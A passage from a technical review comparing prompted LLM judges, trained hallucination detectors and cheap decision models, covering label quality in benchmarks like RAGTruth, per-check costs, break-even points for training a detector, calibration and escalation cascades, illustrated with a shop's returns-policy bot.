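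RAGTruth seems to have the opposite fault, because its annotators overlooked errors. This affects Liu and colleagues' finding that gpt-6-sol flagged 28.8% of sound responses as conflicting with their source. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) relabelled the same 2,675 responses and found 1.68 times as many hallucinated ones. More than 600 of the 1,732 responses that Liu and colleagues counted as sound may therefore contain an error, which is more than the roughly 500 that gpt-6-sol flagged. Nobody has measured how many responses are in both groups, so the judge's true false-alarm rate is unknown. Its 5.9% miss rate is also uncertain, because it may have passed some of the newly found errors.

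Yu and colleagues relabelled the data themselves while developing a detector, so independent confirmation would be valuable. However, their result is consistent with an earlier relabelling of 408 RAGTruth responses, which raised the number of marked passages from 86 to 865.

*Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) checked whether judges' apparent false alarms were genuine. The test planted a false claim and counted a judge's flag as a false alarm if the answer had avoided that claim. Human reviewers examined 25 such flags and found no genuine false alarms. In 22 cases the answer contained a different error, in two the label was wrong, and one case was unclear. With so small a sample, up to about 12% of such flags could still be genuine false alarms.

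Other evidence suggests that judges do flag too much. *LEMON* (2026) used Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, to label RAGTruth-style answers. In a sample that was checked, the model's main error was false alarms, though most of the passages it flagged were real hallucinations and it rarely missed a clear one. Qwen2.5-32B is older and smaller than gpt-6-sol, but it errs in the same direction, so label errors probably do not account for all of the 28.8%.

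Better labels are hard to get. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), annotators with two rounds of training were right about 77% of the time when they checked answers against long texts, and 89% of the time when two of them agreed. If a judge disagrees with a single annotator on this kind of material, it is unclear which of them is wrong.

### A mental-health chatbot

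The worst recent results come from a setting where the judge had no evidence to check replies against and the labels were disputed. For *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions*, Hussain, Malin and colleagues (2026) collected 4,418 exchanges with mental-health chatbots, 87 of which contained a hallucination. GPT-4o-mini, prompted as a judge, caught 9.3% of the hallucinations, GPT-5 caught 15.4%, and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, caught 7.6%. Most of the replies that GPT-5 and o3 flagged were sound.

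Hussain and colleagues propose an alternative that reached an F1 of 0.717, against 0.169 for GPT-4o-mini. In their method, a language model rates each reply on features chosen with the help of clinical experts, such as hedging, invented names and professional tone. A conventional classifier, trained on labelled replies, then classifies the reply from these ratings.

The F1 scores exaggerate the gap between GPT-4o-mini and the classifier. The reported precision, recall and accuracy imply that about half the replies in the test set were hallucinated. On such a set, a detector that flags every reply gets an F1 of 0.667. GPT-4o-mini had a low F1 because it flagged almost nothing, though every reply it flagged was hallucinated. In balanced accuracy, it scored roughly 55% and the classifier roughly 75%. That gap is still large, but the classifier was trained on labelled examples, unlike the judge.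 Another classifier, which used only simple text statistics such as length and punctuation, scored 0.661. The first classifier's advantage over the judge may therefore come as much from training on the labels as from clinical expertise.

The labels themselves are open to question. Three people from different groups, including clinicians, patients and caregivers, had to agree on each label, and a senior expert settled disputes. Hussain and colleagues then measured how well individuals reproduced the labels. The average F1 was 0.536, even after they excluded everyone who scored below 0.2. The nine licensed mental-health providers scored 0.426, and the 15 members of the public scored 0.667. These groups are small, but it is odd for clinicians to do worse than laypeople if the labels record clinical accuracy.

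Some of the labelled hallucinations are false claims about something other than mental health. In one reply, the chatbot introduced itself as "a licensed mental health professional" before giving information about a treatment for depression. The judge gave the reply a hallucination score of 2 out of 10 and called it "mostly accurate". The chatbot has no licence, so the reply contains a hallucination, but a judge that rates the reply as a whole can easily treat the false claim as minor.

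The prompt probably made this more likely. The judge had to look for hallucinations and omissions at once and give a severity score for each, explanations, categories and a confidence level. The prompt's definition of a hallucination covered invented facts and false citations but did not mention a chatbot posing as a human professional. Clearer guidance on what to look for can help a great deal. On a second, public set of mental-health conversations, eight worked examples raised GPT-5's F1 from 0.230 to 0.516. Examples helped much less on the original data, but Hussain and colleagues tried them there only with older GPT models.

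The judge also had nothing to check the replies against, so it could recognise an invented drug, such as "Anxiolyze-500" in one of the paper's illustrations, only by its unfamiliar name. Li and colleagues' judges scored 53% to 56% on a similar task with general responses, so judges can score near chance even when the subject is not therapy. Therapy may still make the task harder, because people disagree about what counts as an error in supportive conversation. To isolate the effect of the subject, a study would have to give the judge clinical guidance as evidence, ask it about hallucinations alone and tell it that a false claim to be human or licensed counts as one.

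## Prompted judges and trained detectors: accuracy and running cost

A shop could follow the mental-health study and train a small model on labelled replies instead of paying to run a large one for every check. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the small model's accuracy and how many replies it checks before the shop has to replace it.

### Making a detector

*MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) introduces a detector intended as a cheap replacement for GPT-4, the most accurate judge in the paper's tests. The detector has 770 million parameters, which is very small for a language model. It takes a document and a sentence and returns a score from 0 to 1 for whether the document supports the sentence.

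To learn this, the model needed thousands of labelled pairs of documents and claims. Few suitable pairs existed, so Tang and colleagues generated 14,000 with language models, half of them from Wikipedia claims. GPT-3.5 split each of these claims into facts, and for each fact GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support it only in combination. For the fact that a customer can return some shoes, the two sentences might be "The shop takes back anything sold at full price" and "The customer paid full price for the shoes". GPT-4 then wrote one document that contained all the sentences and supported the claim, and others that each left out one sentence and were meant not to support it. GPT-4 judged that 53% of these shortened documents still supported the claim, so Tang and colleagues discarded those.

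The other half began with news articles. GPT-4 summarised parts of each article and then labelled whether the text, with one sentence deleted, still supported the summary.

Tang and colleagues added 21,000 examples from ANLI, an older collection of texts and statements, and trained the model on all 35,000. On the ten datasets that then made up LLM-AggreFact, the detector averaged a balanced accuracy of 74.7%, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4. Without the synthetic examples, it averaged 59.9%. Checking about 13,000 claims cost $0.24 in rented computing time, compared with $107 in fees for GPT-4.

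Three members of the team reviewed 80 examples and found about a fifth of the synthetic labels wrong. The reviewers themselves were right 85% to 88% of the time on average before they settled their disagreements. They spent about 100 seconds on each example, so labelling all 35,000 by hand would have taken one person nearly 1,000 hours.

### Newer detectors

More recent detectors use larger base models and often more data. In *HAD*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to insert errors into correct answers, summaries, stories and other texts. They trained models on about 90,000 examples to name the type of error, mark the faulty words and correct them. Training took one pass over the data on four high-end AI chips (H100s).

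In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on FEVER, a collection of claims with Wikipedia articles as evidence. They tested the resulting detector, REAL, on three other collections without further training.

| Detector | Test | Detector's accuracy | Prompted model's accuracy |
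|---|---|---|---|
| HAD, 14 billion parameters | Its own test set, with errors from GPT-4o | 89.1% | 63.1% (GPT-4o) |
| HAD | HaluEval summaries, with errors from ChatGPT | 81.4% | 71.4% (GPT-4o) |
| HAD | HaluEval short answers, with errors from ChatGPT | 86.7% | 86.3% (GPT-4o) |
| HAD | HaluEval general responses, with unprompted errors | 79.9% | 81.3% (GPT-4o) |
| REAL, 8 billion parameters | FEVER | 95.7% | 87.2% (GPT-4o mini) |
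| REAL | Scientific claims | 89.4% | 83.4% (GPT-4o mini) |
| REAL | Climate claims | 74.9% | 65.5% (GPT-4o mini) |
| REAL | COVID-19 claims | 88.9% | 88.6% (GPT-4o mini) |

HAD's 26-point lead on its own test set is weak evidence of how it would perform in other uses, because GPT-4o planted the errors there in the same way as in the training data. The lead shrinks on HaluEval and disappears on the general responses, where the errors arose naturally. A judge that labelled all of those responses hallucination-free would also score about 80%. On FaithBench's hard summaries, HAD's balanced accuracy was 51.9%, barely above guessing. A version that Xu and colleagues trained only to answer yes or no reached 57.7%.

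A small model also has less stored knowledge. HAD often missed plain factual mistakes, with an F1 of 35.9% for wrongly recalled facts and 26.9% for muddled or wrongly combined facts. Adding a Wikipedia passage raised F1 to 52.2% for muddled or wrongly combined facts, but only to 37.8% for wrongly recalled ones. On the same test set, gpt-6-sol caught 72% of the factual contradictions without any evidence. The measures differ, because HAD had to name the exact type of error, but a large judge is probably the better choice when there is no source to check against.

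REAL's results are better evidence that training can carry over to new subjects, as long as the detector still compares a claim with a text. But GPT-4o mini was a small model even in 2024. Deng and colleagues also left out claims that the evidence could neither support nor refute, and a shop's bot will make many of those.

Their study also found that ordinary training made the model more accurate but less dependent on the source, a fault that may not show up in an accuracy score. After each verdict, they deleted the sentences that the model had cited as evidence and asked again. On FEVER, a detector with ordinary training kept 89% of its original accuracy, so it usually gave the same verdict without the evidence. The untrained Llama model kept 56%. In the shop example, a detector with this fault could approve "30 days" because most shops allow 30 days.

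REAL avoids this by training on each claim twice, once with the evidence and once without it, when the correct answer is "not enough information". It kept about 1% of its accuracy after the evidence was deleted. But this training reduced its accuracy on the climate claims to 74.9%, compared with 84.5% for the detector with ordinary training.

Companies also sell trained detectors as a service. In *Luna-2*, Goel, Dsouza and colleagues (2026) describe the detectors of their employer, Galileo. Each detector is an add-on to a shared language model, about 3% of the model's size, so one graphics processor (GPU) can run hundreds of different checks. They put the price at $0.02 per million tokens and the delay at 150 milliseconds, compared with $2 and three seconds for GPT-4.1 as a judge. They also report that the detectors match or beat such judges in accuracy. They used about 100,000 examples to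 train the detector that checks answers against a source, but say that 2,000 to 5,000 are enough for stable results.

The reported savings are hard to reconcile with the paper's prices. Goel and colleagues report that the service handles more than 100 billion tokens a month and saves customers over $30 million a year. At $2 per million tokens, using GPT-4.1 to read 100 billion tokens a month would cost $2.4 million a year. In their tests the judge also reasoned at length and answered each question three times, which would add to the cost, but probably not enough to explain the reported savings.

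Splunk's product page *Eval-G1 evaluation models* advertises a similar service that costs up to 98% less than a frontier judge and returns a verdict in about a third of a second. Customers supply a few dozen expert labels, which the software expands into thousands of training examples.

Xu, Deng, Goel and their colleagues all compared their detectors with models that are now much weaker than the best available. It is unclear how the detectors would compare with a judge such as gpt-6-sol on the same items.

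### When the task changes

A detector can do well on the task it learned and badly on one that looks similar. *VERITAS* (Ramamurthy, Rajeev and colleagues, 2024) tested a later, 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck. It scored 77.4 on LLM-AggreFact, slightly above GPT-4 Turbo's 76.1. But it scored well below GPT-4 Turbo on two sets of dialogues (64.6 against 76.0, and 55.3 against 69.2) and on questions about company finances (58.1 against 73.9).

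Ramamurthy and colleagues responded by training an 8-billion-parameter detector on about 120,000 English examples that also covered summaries, question answering and dialogue. It scored 73.6 and 74.5 on the dialogues and 74.0 on LLM-AggreFact, where MiniCheck scored higher. For Spanish, they added another 37,000 translated examples.

The shop can change its returns policy without retraining the detector, because the detector receives the policy as input. If the labelling standard changes, the shop has to retrain the detector on examples labelled by the new standard. Goel and colleagues write that a small in-house dataset is enough to adapt one of their detectors to a new domain, so later rounds of training may cost much less than the first.

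### Twelve prompted models and one detector

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, compared 12 prompted models with the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck and also examined the labels. The best prompted models were OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both are now outdated, but the study still shows how much bad labels can affect a ranking.

The study drew on 14 benchmarks. Removing statements that made no sense on their own or nearly copied the document left 1,749 items, about half of them supported. Four of the prompted models judged every item, and on 40% of them, at least one model disagreed with the label. LLM judges then reviewed the reasoning behind each disagreement and approved it in 344 cases. Two of the authors read each of these cases.

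Of the 344 cases, 117 had the wrong label, 159 were ambiguous, and 68 were mistakes by the model. About 16% of the collection was therefore mislabelled or ambiguous. In one ambiguous case, the right verdict depended on whether the reader knew that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United.

Seo and colleagues corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous items and ranked nine of the models again. They left out the four models that had helped find the errors.

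| Model | Macro-F1 before cleaning | Rank | Macro-F1 after cleaning | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 1 | 86.0 | 1 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 | 2 | 81.2 | 5 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 3 | 85.4 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, trained to reason | 70.8 | 4 | 82.9 | 3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, trained to reason | 69.7 | 5 | 81.7 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68.9 | 6 | 81.2 | 6 |

Every score rose, but MiniCheck's rose least, and it fell from second place to fifth. Part of the fall may come from the cleaning procedure, in which people reread an item only if a prompted model had disagreed with its label. If MiniCheck was right but the label and all four prompted models were wrong, the wrong label would have stayed. Excluding those four models from the ranking helps only partly, since other prompted models may make similar judgments.

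The same selection probably explains why o1 scored only 9.4 on the ambiguous items while MiniCheck scored 30.9. Every item in this group was included because a prompted model had disagreed with its label, so prompted models could be expected to score low. Seo and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that the benchmarks label ambiguous cases by different rules.

The models in the table worked without examples. When Seo and colleagues added nine worked examples to the prompt, 11 of the 12 prompted models improved. The ordinary version of Llama 3.3 70B rose from 78.1 to 84.8, and o1 rose from 85.4 to 88.7, the best result in the study and 7.5 points above MiniCheck. Examples from other sources do not always help, since HalluJudge's five examples lowered the scores of both its judges. But examples are easy to try, and a comparison that leaves them out may understate how well prompted judges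 do against the detector.

Most of MiniCheck's shortfall came from claims that need several steps of reasoning. On items from LLM-AggreFact, it scored 82.0, close to the 85.4 that o1 scored with examples in its prompt. On Hover, where a claim combines facts from several Wikipedia articles, MiniCheck scored 74.9 and o1 scored 85.3. On CoverBench, which includes financial tables and structured data, MiniCheck scored 59.3 and o1 scored 75.1.

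Better training data closed some of this gap. Seo and colleagues had a large model follow chains of facts across Wikipedia articles and write claims that depended on the whole chain. Adding 25,200 of these examples to the training data of an 8-billion-parameter detector raised its score from 75.6 to 81.0 on Hover and from 58.5 to 66.0 on CoverBench. Training also greatly improves accuracy at a given model size. MiniCheck scored 14 points higher than the slightly larger Llama 3.1 8B, which was only prompted. If the shop's policy has many exceptions that depend on one another, the shop should test a detector specifically on those cases.

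### What one check costs

The fee for a prompted judge is

cost = calls × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price).

Many models reason before they answer, and providers bill this hidden reasoning as output.

Suppose the shop's policy takes 4,000 tokens, the instructions 200 and the bot's reply 400. The reply contains 20 claims of 20 tokens each, and each verdict takes 30 tokens. Input tokens cost $2 per million and output tokens cost $10 per million, as they did for gpt-6-sol when Liu and colleagues tested it.

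| Method | Calls | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole reply, verdict only | 1 | 4,600 | 30 | $0.0095 |
| Whole reply, with 1,000 tokens of hidden reasoning | 1 | 4,600 | 1,030 | $0.0195 |
| Each claim separately, verdict only | 20 | 84,400 | 600 | $0.175 |

Judging the whole reply in one call costs about a cent. Checking each claim separately costs 18 times as much, mainly because the judge receives the policy 20 times, which alone costs $0.16. The call that splits the reply into claims would add about half a cent.

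Some providers charge less for text that repeats the beginning of an earlier prompt. With a 90% discount, for example, the 20 checks would cost about 4 cents, provided the policy comes before the claim in each prompt.

The shop could also ask for all the verdicts in one call. Tang and colleagues tested this with GPT-4 on summaries of interviews and council meetings. Judging all the sentences of a summary together cut the total fee from $16.70 to $6.72 and barely changed accuracy. In a separate test on the full benchmark, they split sentences into smaller facts and checked each one. This raised the fee from $107 to $212 and balanced accuracy by only 0.3 points.

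Sending less of the source also saves money. In Kumar and colleagues' test, 11% of the policy was nearly enough. If it were enough, each check of a whole reply would need only 440 tokens of policy and cost about a quarter of a cent.

### Measured fees and delays

Liu and colleagues recorded what gpt-6-sol cost on each type of hallucination when it gave no explanation.

| Type | Fee per 1,000 checks | Average delay |
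|---|---|---|
| Factual contradiction | $2.06 | 1.8 seconds |
| Factual fabrication | $2.17 | 1.6 seconds |
| Conflict with context | $4.10 | 2.0 seconds |
| Logical inconsistency | $2.72 | 2.2 seconds |
| Breach of instructions | $3.71 | 2.6 seconds |

Checks against a source cost the most because their prompts are the longest. Each took about 1,600 input tokens and 80 output tokens, judging by what the same prompts cost on a model with almost no charge for output, so input made up roughly four fifths of the fee. Output made up about half the fee for factual checks, which had no source.

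Li and colleagues timed a range of judges on 120 judgments. Only a third were hallucination checks, and the rest were about which of two responses was better, so the figures are a rough guide. GPT-6 Astra cost $12.18 per 1,000 judgments and GPT-4.1 mini cost $0.39. These fees account for hidden reasoning and discounts for repeated text.

A more expensive judge can be less accurate. GPT-5.6 Sol cost half as much as GPT-6 Astra and was 1.1 points more accurate across 4,850 judgments. On HaluEval's short answers, the judges' accuracy differed by only a few points, so GPT-6 Astra may offer little benefit over GPT-4.1 mini on that kind of text, despite costing 31 times as much.

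Delay matters most if the shop holds back each reply until the verdict arrives. The median delay was 1.89 seconds for GPT-6 Astra and 0.55 seconds for GPT-4.1 mini. One in twenty verdicts took at least 3.9 seconds with GPT-6 Astra and at least 23 seconds with Qwen3.6, an open model on a hosted service, partly because the service limited the number of requests. A shop that waits for verdicts therefore needs a rule for late ones, such as sending the reply unchecked or telling the customer that a member of staff will answer.

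### When a detector pays for itself

A detector has a fixed cost at the start and then saves money on every judgment. It breaks even at

number of judgments = fixed cost / (judge's cost per judgment − detector's cost per judgment).

If the judge is gpt-6-sol at $4.10 per 1,000 checks and the detector costs $0.05, the detector saves $4.05 per 1,000 checks. Five cents is a reasonable figure for a hosted detector, since 1,000 checks of 1,600 tokens would cost about 3 cents at Galileo's price. If building the detector costs $5,000, it breaks even after 5,000 / 0.00405, or about 1.2 million checks. That $5,000 would pay for 5,000 human labels at 100 seconds each and $36 an hour, but not for any computing or engineering.

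How long that takes depends on how much the shop checks and which judge it would otherwise use. The table is based on the bot sending a million replies a month.

| Situation | Judgments to break even | Time |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-sol on every reply | 1.2 million | 5 weeks |
| gpt-6-sol on 5% of replies | 1.2 million | 2 years |
| gpt-6-sol on 1% of replies | 1.2 million | 10 years |
| GPT-6 Astra on every reply | 0.4 million | 12 days |
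| GPT-4.1 mini on every reply | 14.7 million | 15 months |
| gpt-6-sol on every reply, with 4 minutes of work per label | 3.0 million | 3 months |

Four minutes is what Seo and colleagues' annotators needed on average for their difficult items.

According to Splunk, teams that use frontier judges check only 1% to 5% of their traffic because of the cost. Judging a 5% sample would cost this shop about $205 a month. That sample is enough to estimate how often the bot hallucinates, and a detector used only for that purpose would take two years to recover its cost. But sampling leaves 95% of false promises unchecked. If the shop wants to block them, the detector's cost should be compared with that of judging every reply, which would be $4,100 a month with gpt-6-sol.

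If the task changes often, retraining can cost more than the detector saves. If the shop had to spend $5,000 on retraining every quarter, it would need about 410,000 judgments a month to break even. If it had to retrain every month, the detector would cost $950 a month more than the judge, even at a million judgments a month.

The detector can cost much more than 5 cents per 1,000 checks if the shop runs it on its own hardware. Tang and colleagues paid $0.80 an hour for a GPU and kept it busy, so their 13,000 checks took about 18 minutes. A live bot needs a detector available at all times, and keeping the same GPU on all month would cost about $584. Even without training costs, the shop would have to check more than 140,000 replies a month before the GPU cost less than gpt-6-sol's fees. A hosted service spreads this expense over many customers.

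The shop could lower the fixed cost by having gpt-6-sol label 35,000 examples for about $144, but the detector would then learn the judge's mistakes along with its correct verdicts. The shop could also skip training by downloading MiniCheck, which is free, though MiniCheck's scores on dialogues are a reason to test it on the bot's own replies first.

The break-even formula leaves out any difference in accuracy between the judge and the detector. If the detector misses one more hallucination than the judge in every 1,000 replies, and each miss costs the shop more than $4.05, the detector no longer saves money. Refunding one pair of shoes outside the returns period could cost far more than that.

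The calculation also assumes that the alternative is a generative judge. A decision model needs no training by the user and can cost only a few cents per 1,000 checks, so using a trained detector instead may save almost nothing to offset the cost of training.

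## Cheaper judging: decision models and escalation

A decision model follows written instructions like any other prompted judge, but it returns only a probability for each allowed label. According to AI Engineer's conference profile *Jev CEO*, TypeSafe introduced this kind of interface with JEV, which it announced on 15 September 2026. Within weeks, several other companies offered their own decision models.

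The shop would send the model a question (does the policy support every claim in the reply?), a criterion for each label, the policy, the customer's question and the bot's reply. The model might return 0.97 for "hallucinated" and 0.03 for "sound". The software has no text to parse, but staff get no explanation of what is wrong with the reply.

### Why a label costs less than text

A language model reads its whole prompt in one pass through the network. It then needs another pass for each token it writes, and these passes must run one after another. A judge that writes 80 tokens therefore makes about 80 passes, while a decision model makes one. *Our Own Jev* (2026) also notes that a generative judge sometimes writes prose when the software needs JSON, which a decision model cannot do.

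Liu and colleagues tested five decision models, which cost 0.5% to 10% as much as gpt-6-sol. The models took 0.2 to 0.6 seconds on average to respond, compared with 1.6 to 2.6 seconds for gpt-6-sol.

Decision models respond faster largely because they don't write text, but they are cheap mainly because their vendors charge so little per token. Output made up only about a fifth of gpt-6-sol's fee for checks against a source, and a decision model has to read the prompt too. OpenAI charges $2 per million input tokens for gpt-6-sol but $0.10 for gpt-6-luna, which Liu and colleagues used as a decision model. Perplexity charges $0.02 for its model, the Decider. If gpt-6-luna also wrote 80 tokens per verdict, 1,000 checks against a source would cost about 20 cents instead of 16. Skipping the text saves much more when the alternative is a judge that reasons at length.

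### Who does the training

The shop does no training itself because it uses a model that the vendor has already trained to make decisions. *Jevidence* (2026) distinguishes two ways of using a language model as a classifier. A developer can prompt an ordinary model and compare the probabilities it gives to the allowed answers, or train the model further for classification. Vendors of decision models generally train them further.

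This extra training can be limited to an adapter, a small set of added weights. In *Our Own Jev*, the developers trained only an adapter and kept an open model's existing output layer, which they read at the one position where the answer would appear. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports that Perplexity made the Decider by training Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, on 626,033 examples. TypeSafe calls its method "Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions" but has not disclosed JEV's training data.

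Unlike the trained detectors described earlier, a decision model takes its standard from the prompt. *System One Models for Wireless Decision-Making* (2026), which uses TypeSafe's name for decision models, explains that the input includes the question and the allowed answers, so a new task needs no new output layer.

Undisclosed training data also makes test scores harder to trust. Li and colleagues could not rule out that JEV had seen items from their benchmarks during training.

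### Accuracy by kind of error

For each type of hallucination, this table compares gpt-6-sol with the best of Liu and colleagues' five decision models.

| Type | Best decision model | Its balanced accuracy | gpt-6-sol's balanced accuracy | Decision model's fee per 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual contradiction | Decider | 78.9% | 81.6% | 1 cent |
| Factual fabrication | gpt-6-luna | 82.7% | 82.1% | 6 cents |
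| Conflict with context | Decider | 82.7% | 82.7% | 3 cents |
| Logical inconsistency | Decider | 73.3% | 77.1% | 2 cents |
| Breach of instructions | Decider | 71.1% | 78.9% | 2 cents |

The best decision model matched gpt-6-sol on conflicts with context and came within three points of it on both factual types. It trailed by about four points on logic and eight on instructions.

Checking logic and instructions often takes several steps, and a decision model can't write them out as it works. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) measured the effect of this by having two models of the same size and family choose the correct one of two responses to difficult questions. The decision model, Kev-4B, was right 67% of the time, and Qwen3.5-4B was right 66% of the time without reasoning. Allowing Qwen to write up to 4,000 tokens of reasoning first raised its accuracy to 84%, but a typical judgment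 then took 117 seconds instead of less than one.

Reasoning probably does not explain the whole gap in Liu and colleagues' test. The fees imply that gpt-6-sol produced only about 100 tokens per verdict, including any hidden reasoning, so it may also be a stronger model.

The decision model gpt-6-luna was the best at detecting fabrications, but it flagged 70% of sound responses when checking them against a source and 89% on the instruction task. A team that chose it for its fabrication score would get a nearly useless judge for the other two tasks.

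### How far the tie on context conflicts can be trusted

The tie between the Decider and gpt-6-sol is an average over quite different results. The Decider was ten points worse on summaries (72% against 82%) and seven points better on texts written from structured data (86% against 79%). The model that wrote the response made an even larger difference:

| Responses written by | Decider | gpt-6-sol |
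|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 54% | 80% |
| Llama 2 | 85% | 78% |
| Mistral 7B | 85% | 81% |

On responses from the GPT models, the Decider was barely better than guessing, possibly because stronger models make subtler mistakes. The Decider caught only 42% of the responses with only subtle errors, while gpt-6-sol caught 78%. If the shop's bot runs on a strong model, the row for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 may be a better guide than the overall tie.

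The labels may also favour the Decider. It flagged about 700 of the 2,675 responses, and few of these were sound according to the original labels. But Yu and colleagues relabelled the same responses and found errors in almost 1,600. If they are right, the Decider missed at least 55% of the faulty responses, even if every response it flagged was faulty. gpt-6-sol flagged nearly 1,400, so it could have caught up to 87%.

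The evidence that a decision model can come close to an expensive judge is firmer for short answers. On HaluEval's short answers, Li and colleagues measured 87.3% for JEV, about a point below GPT-6 Astra. On the 240 answers with corrected labels, JEV scored 95.8%, 2.5 points below GPT-6. The true gap may therefore be somewhat larger than the one measured with the original labels, but it is still small for a judge that costs 277 times less. In the timing test, JEV cost 4.4 cents per 1,000 judgments.

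### Passing on the doubtful cases

A decision model can also act as a filter for a better judge. Escalation, also called a cascade, works like this:

1. The decision model returns a probability for each label.
2. The software takes the largest probability as the confidence.
3. If the confidence is at or above a threshold, the software accepts the verdict.
4. Otherwise, another judge receives the item, and its verdict replaces the decision model's.

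Suppose the shop sets the threshold at 0.9. The bot writes that a customer has 60 days to return shoes, and the decision model gives "hallucinated" a probability of 0.97. This is above the threshold, so the software blocks the reply without calling the other judge.

The bot then writes, "We accept worn shoes if they are faulty or still in their box." The policy accepts worn shoes only if they are faulty. The decision model gives "sound" 0.62 and "hallucinated" 0.38. The confidence is 0.62, so the software sends the policy, the question and the reply, but not the decision model's verdict, to gpt-6-sol. gpt-6-sol returns "hallucinated", and the shop blocks a reply that the decision model alone would have let through.

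The average cost per item is

cost = first judge's cost + share passed on × second judge's cost.

If the Decider checked every reply and passed 20% of them on to gpt-6-sol, 1,000 checks would cost about $0.03 + 0.2 × $4.10 = $0.85, compared with $4.10 for using gpt-6-sol on all of them. Four in five customers would wait about a third of a second for the check, and the rest would wait more than two seconds because both judges would have to run.

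### An earlier version without a judge's confidence

The idea of escalating only uncertain cases is older than decision models. The method in *Verify when Uncertain* (Xue, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) first drew ten answers to each question from the model under test. If the answers agreed closely, it treated the model's answer as sound, and if they disagreed widely, it flagged the answer. It called a second model only for cases in between. That model answered the same question ten times, and the method flagged the original answer if the two models' answers conflicted. The second model only supplied answers for comparison and did not judge any text.

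With Llama 3 70B as the second model, the method could skip 13.5% to 28% of the calls to that model, depending on the question set, and keep 95% of the improvement in detection. Keeping 70% of the improvement still required 40% to 49% of the calls. Even a second model weaker than the one being tested could improve detection, as long as it did not have too much influence on the verdict.

These savings are modest, and the method needs ten extra answers to determine whether to call the second model. Like other sampling methods, it also tends to miss errors that repeat across answers. A decision model gives a measure of confidence in a single pass, so the first stage costs much less.

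### Escalation among decision models

Liu and colleagues tested whether decision models could correct one another without a generative judge. For each type of hallucination, they took the three most accurate models and had the strongest judge every item. It passed the items it was least confident about to the second model, which could pass some on to the third. Confidence levels differ between models, so Liu and colleagues set the share of items to pass on instead of using the same confidence threshold for every model.

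They tried 36 combinations of these shares. One column shows the best result, which is optimistic because they chose the combination using the same items they tested it on. For the next column, they chose it using four fifths of the items and tested it on the rest.

| Type | Escalation, best combination | Escalation, combination chosen on other items | gpt-6-sol | Cost relative to gpt-6-sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
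| Factual contradiction | 82.2% | 81.7% | 81.6% | 1.3% |
| Factual fabrication | 84.6% | 84.4% | 82.1% | 3.3% |
| Conflict with context | 84.6% | 84.2% | 82.7% | 1.3% |
| Logical inconsistency | 73.3% | 73.3% | 77.1% | 0.6% |
| Breach of instructions | 71.8% | 71.4% | 78.9% | 1.6% |

On the first three types, escalation matched or beat gpt-6-sol at 1% to 3% of its cost. It is safer to say it matched, because chance could explain all three leads under the fairer choice of combination. Escalation's gains of 1.6 to 2.8 points over the strongest decision model alone are more certain.

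For conflicts with context, the best arrangement was a simple one in which the Decider passed its least certain 20% of responses to JEV, whose verdict was final. JEV is no more accurate than the Decider overall, but it did better on those responses. Passing on more than 20% to 30% eventually lowered accuracy on these three types, because weaker models then overruled the strongest one where it was usually right.

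With majority voting, two weaker models can outvote the strongest on any item. Voting gained about one point on the factual types and did worse than the strongest model alone on the other three. Escalation was more accurate than voting on all five types, and cheaper because it made only 1.0 to 1.3 calls per item instead of three.

Escalation did not close the gap on logic or instructions. For logic, the best combination escalated nothing. The decision models made many of the same mistakes there, and their confidence was less useful for identifying wrong verdicts.

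### Calibration and the order of errors

A judge is well calibrated if about 90% of the verdicts it gives with 0.9 confidence are correct, about 70% of those with 0.7 confidence, and so on. To measure calibration error, researchers group the verdicts by confidence and calculate the difference between each group's average confidence and its share of correct verdicts. They then average these differences, giving larger groups more weight.

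Suppose a judge makes 60 decisions with an average confidence of 0.95, of which 51 (85%) are right, and 40 with an average of 0.70, of which 28 (70%) are right. Then

calibration error = 0.6 × |0.85 − 0.95| + 0.4 × |0.70 − 0.70| = 0.06.

Liu and colleagues measured errors of 0.08 to 0.14 for four of the decision models, 0.19 for gpt-6-luna and 0.16 for gpt-6-sol. All six were overconfident on average.

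Vendors advertise calibrated probabilities, but *TypedBench* (2026) notes that existing evaluations did not directly test this claim. Calibration seems to depend heavily on the material. Subramanian measured an error of only 0.02 for a later version of JEV on choices between two responses, the lowest of any judge in that study. In Liu and colleagues' test, the dataset explained 58% of the variation in the decision models' overconfidence, while the choice of model explained 15%. A good figure from a vendor is therefore weak evidence that the model would be well calibrated on the shop's replies.

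Escalation needs wrong verdicts to have lower confidence than right ones, and good calibration does not guarantee this. A judge that is right 80% of the time and always reports 0.8 is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its wrong verdicts from its right ones. Another judge might report 0.99 when it is right and 0.95 when it is wrong. It is overconfident, but escalating every verdict below 0.97 would catch all its errors.

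Researchers measure this ordering by how often a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen error, where 50% is chance. Liu and colleagues' decision models averaged between 67% and 73%. They scored highest on fabrications (75%) and conflicts with context (74%) and lowest on instructions (64%). In Li and colleagues' test on HaluEval's short answers, the decision model JEV and the generative judge GPT-6 both reached 83%, so a decision model's confidence does not always separate correct verdicts from errors better than a generative judge's.

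In Liu and colleagues' test, gpt-6-sol gave at least 0.9 confidence to 88% of its decisions, and those decisions included 69% of its errors. If the shop used it as the first judge and passed on everything below 0.9, only 31% of its errors would reach the second judge. Cloudflare's decision model, Clef, made only 10% of its errors at 0.9 confidence or above, but only a quarter of its decisions were in that range. The shop would have to pass on the other three quarters and would lose most of the saving.

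### Escalating to a stronger judge

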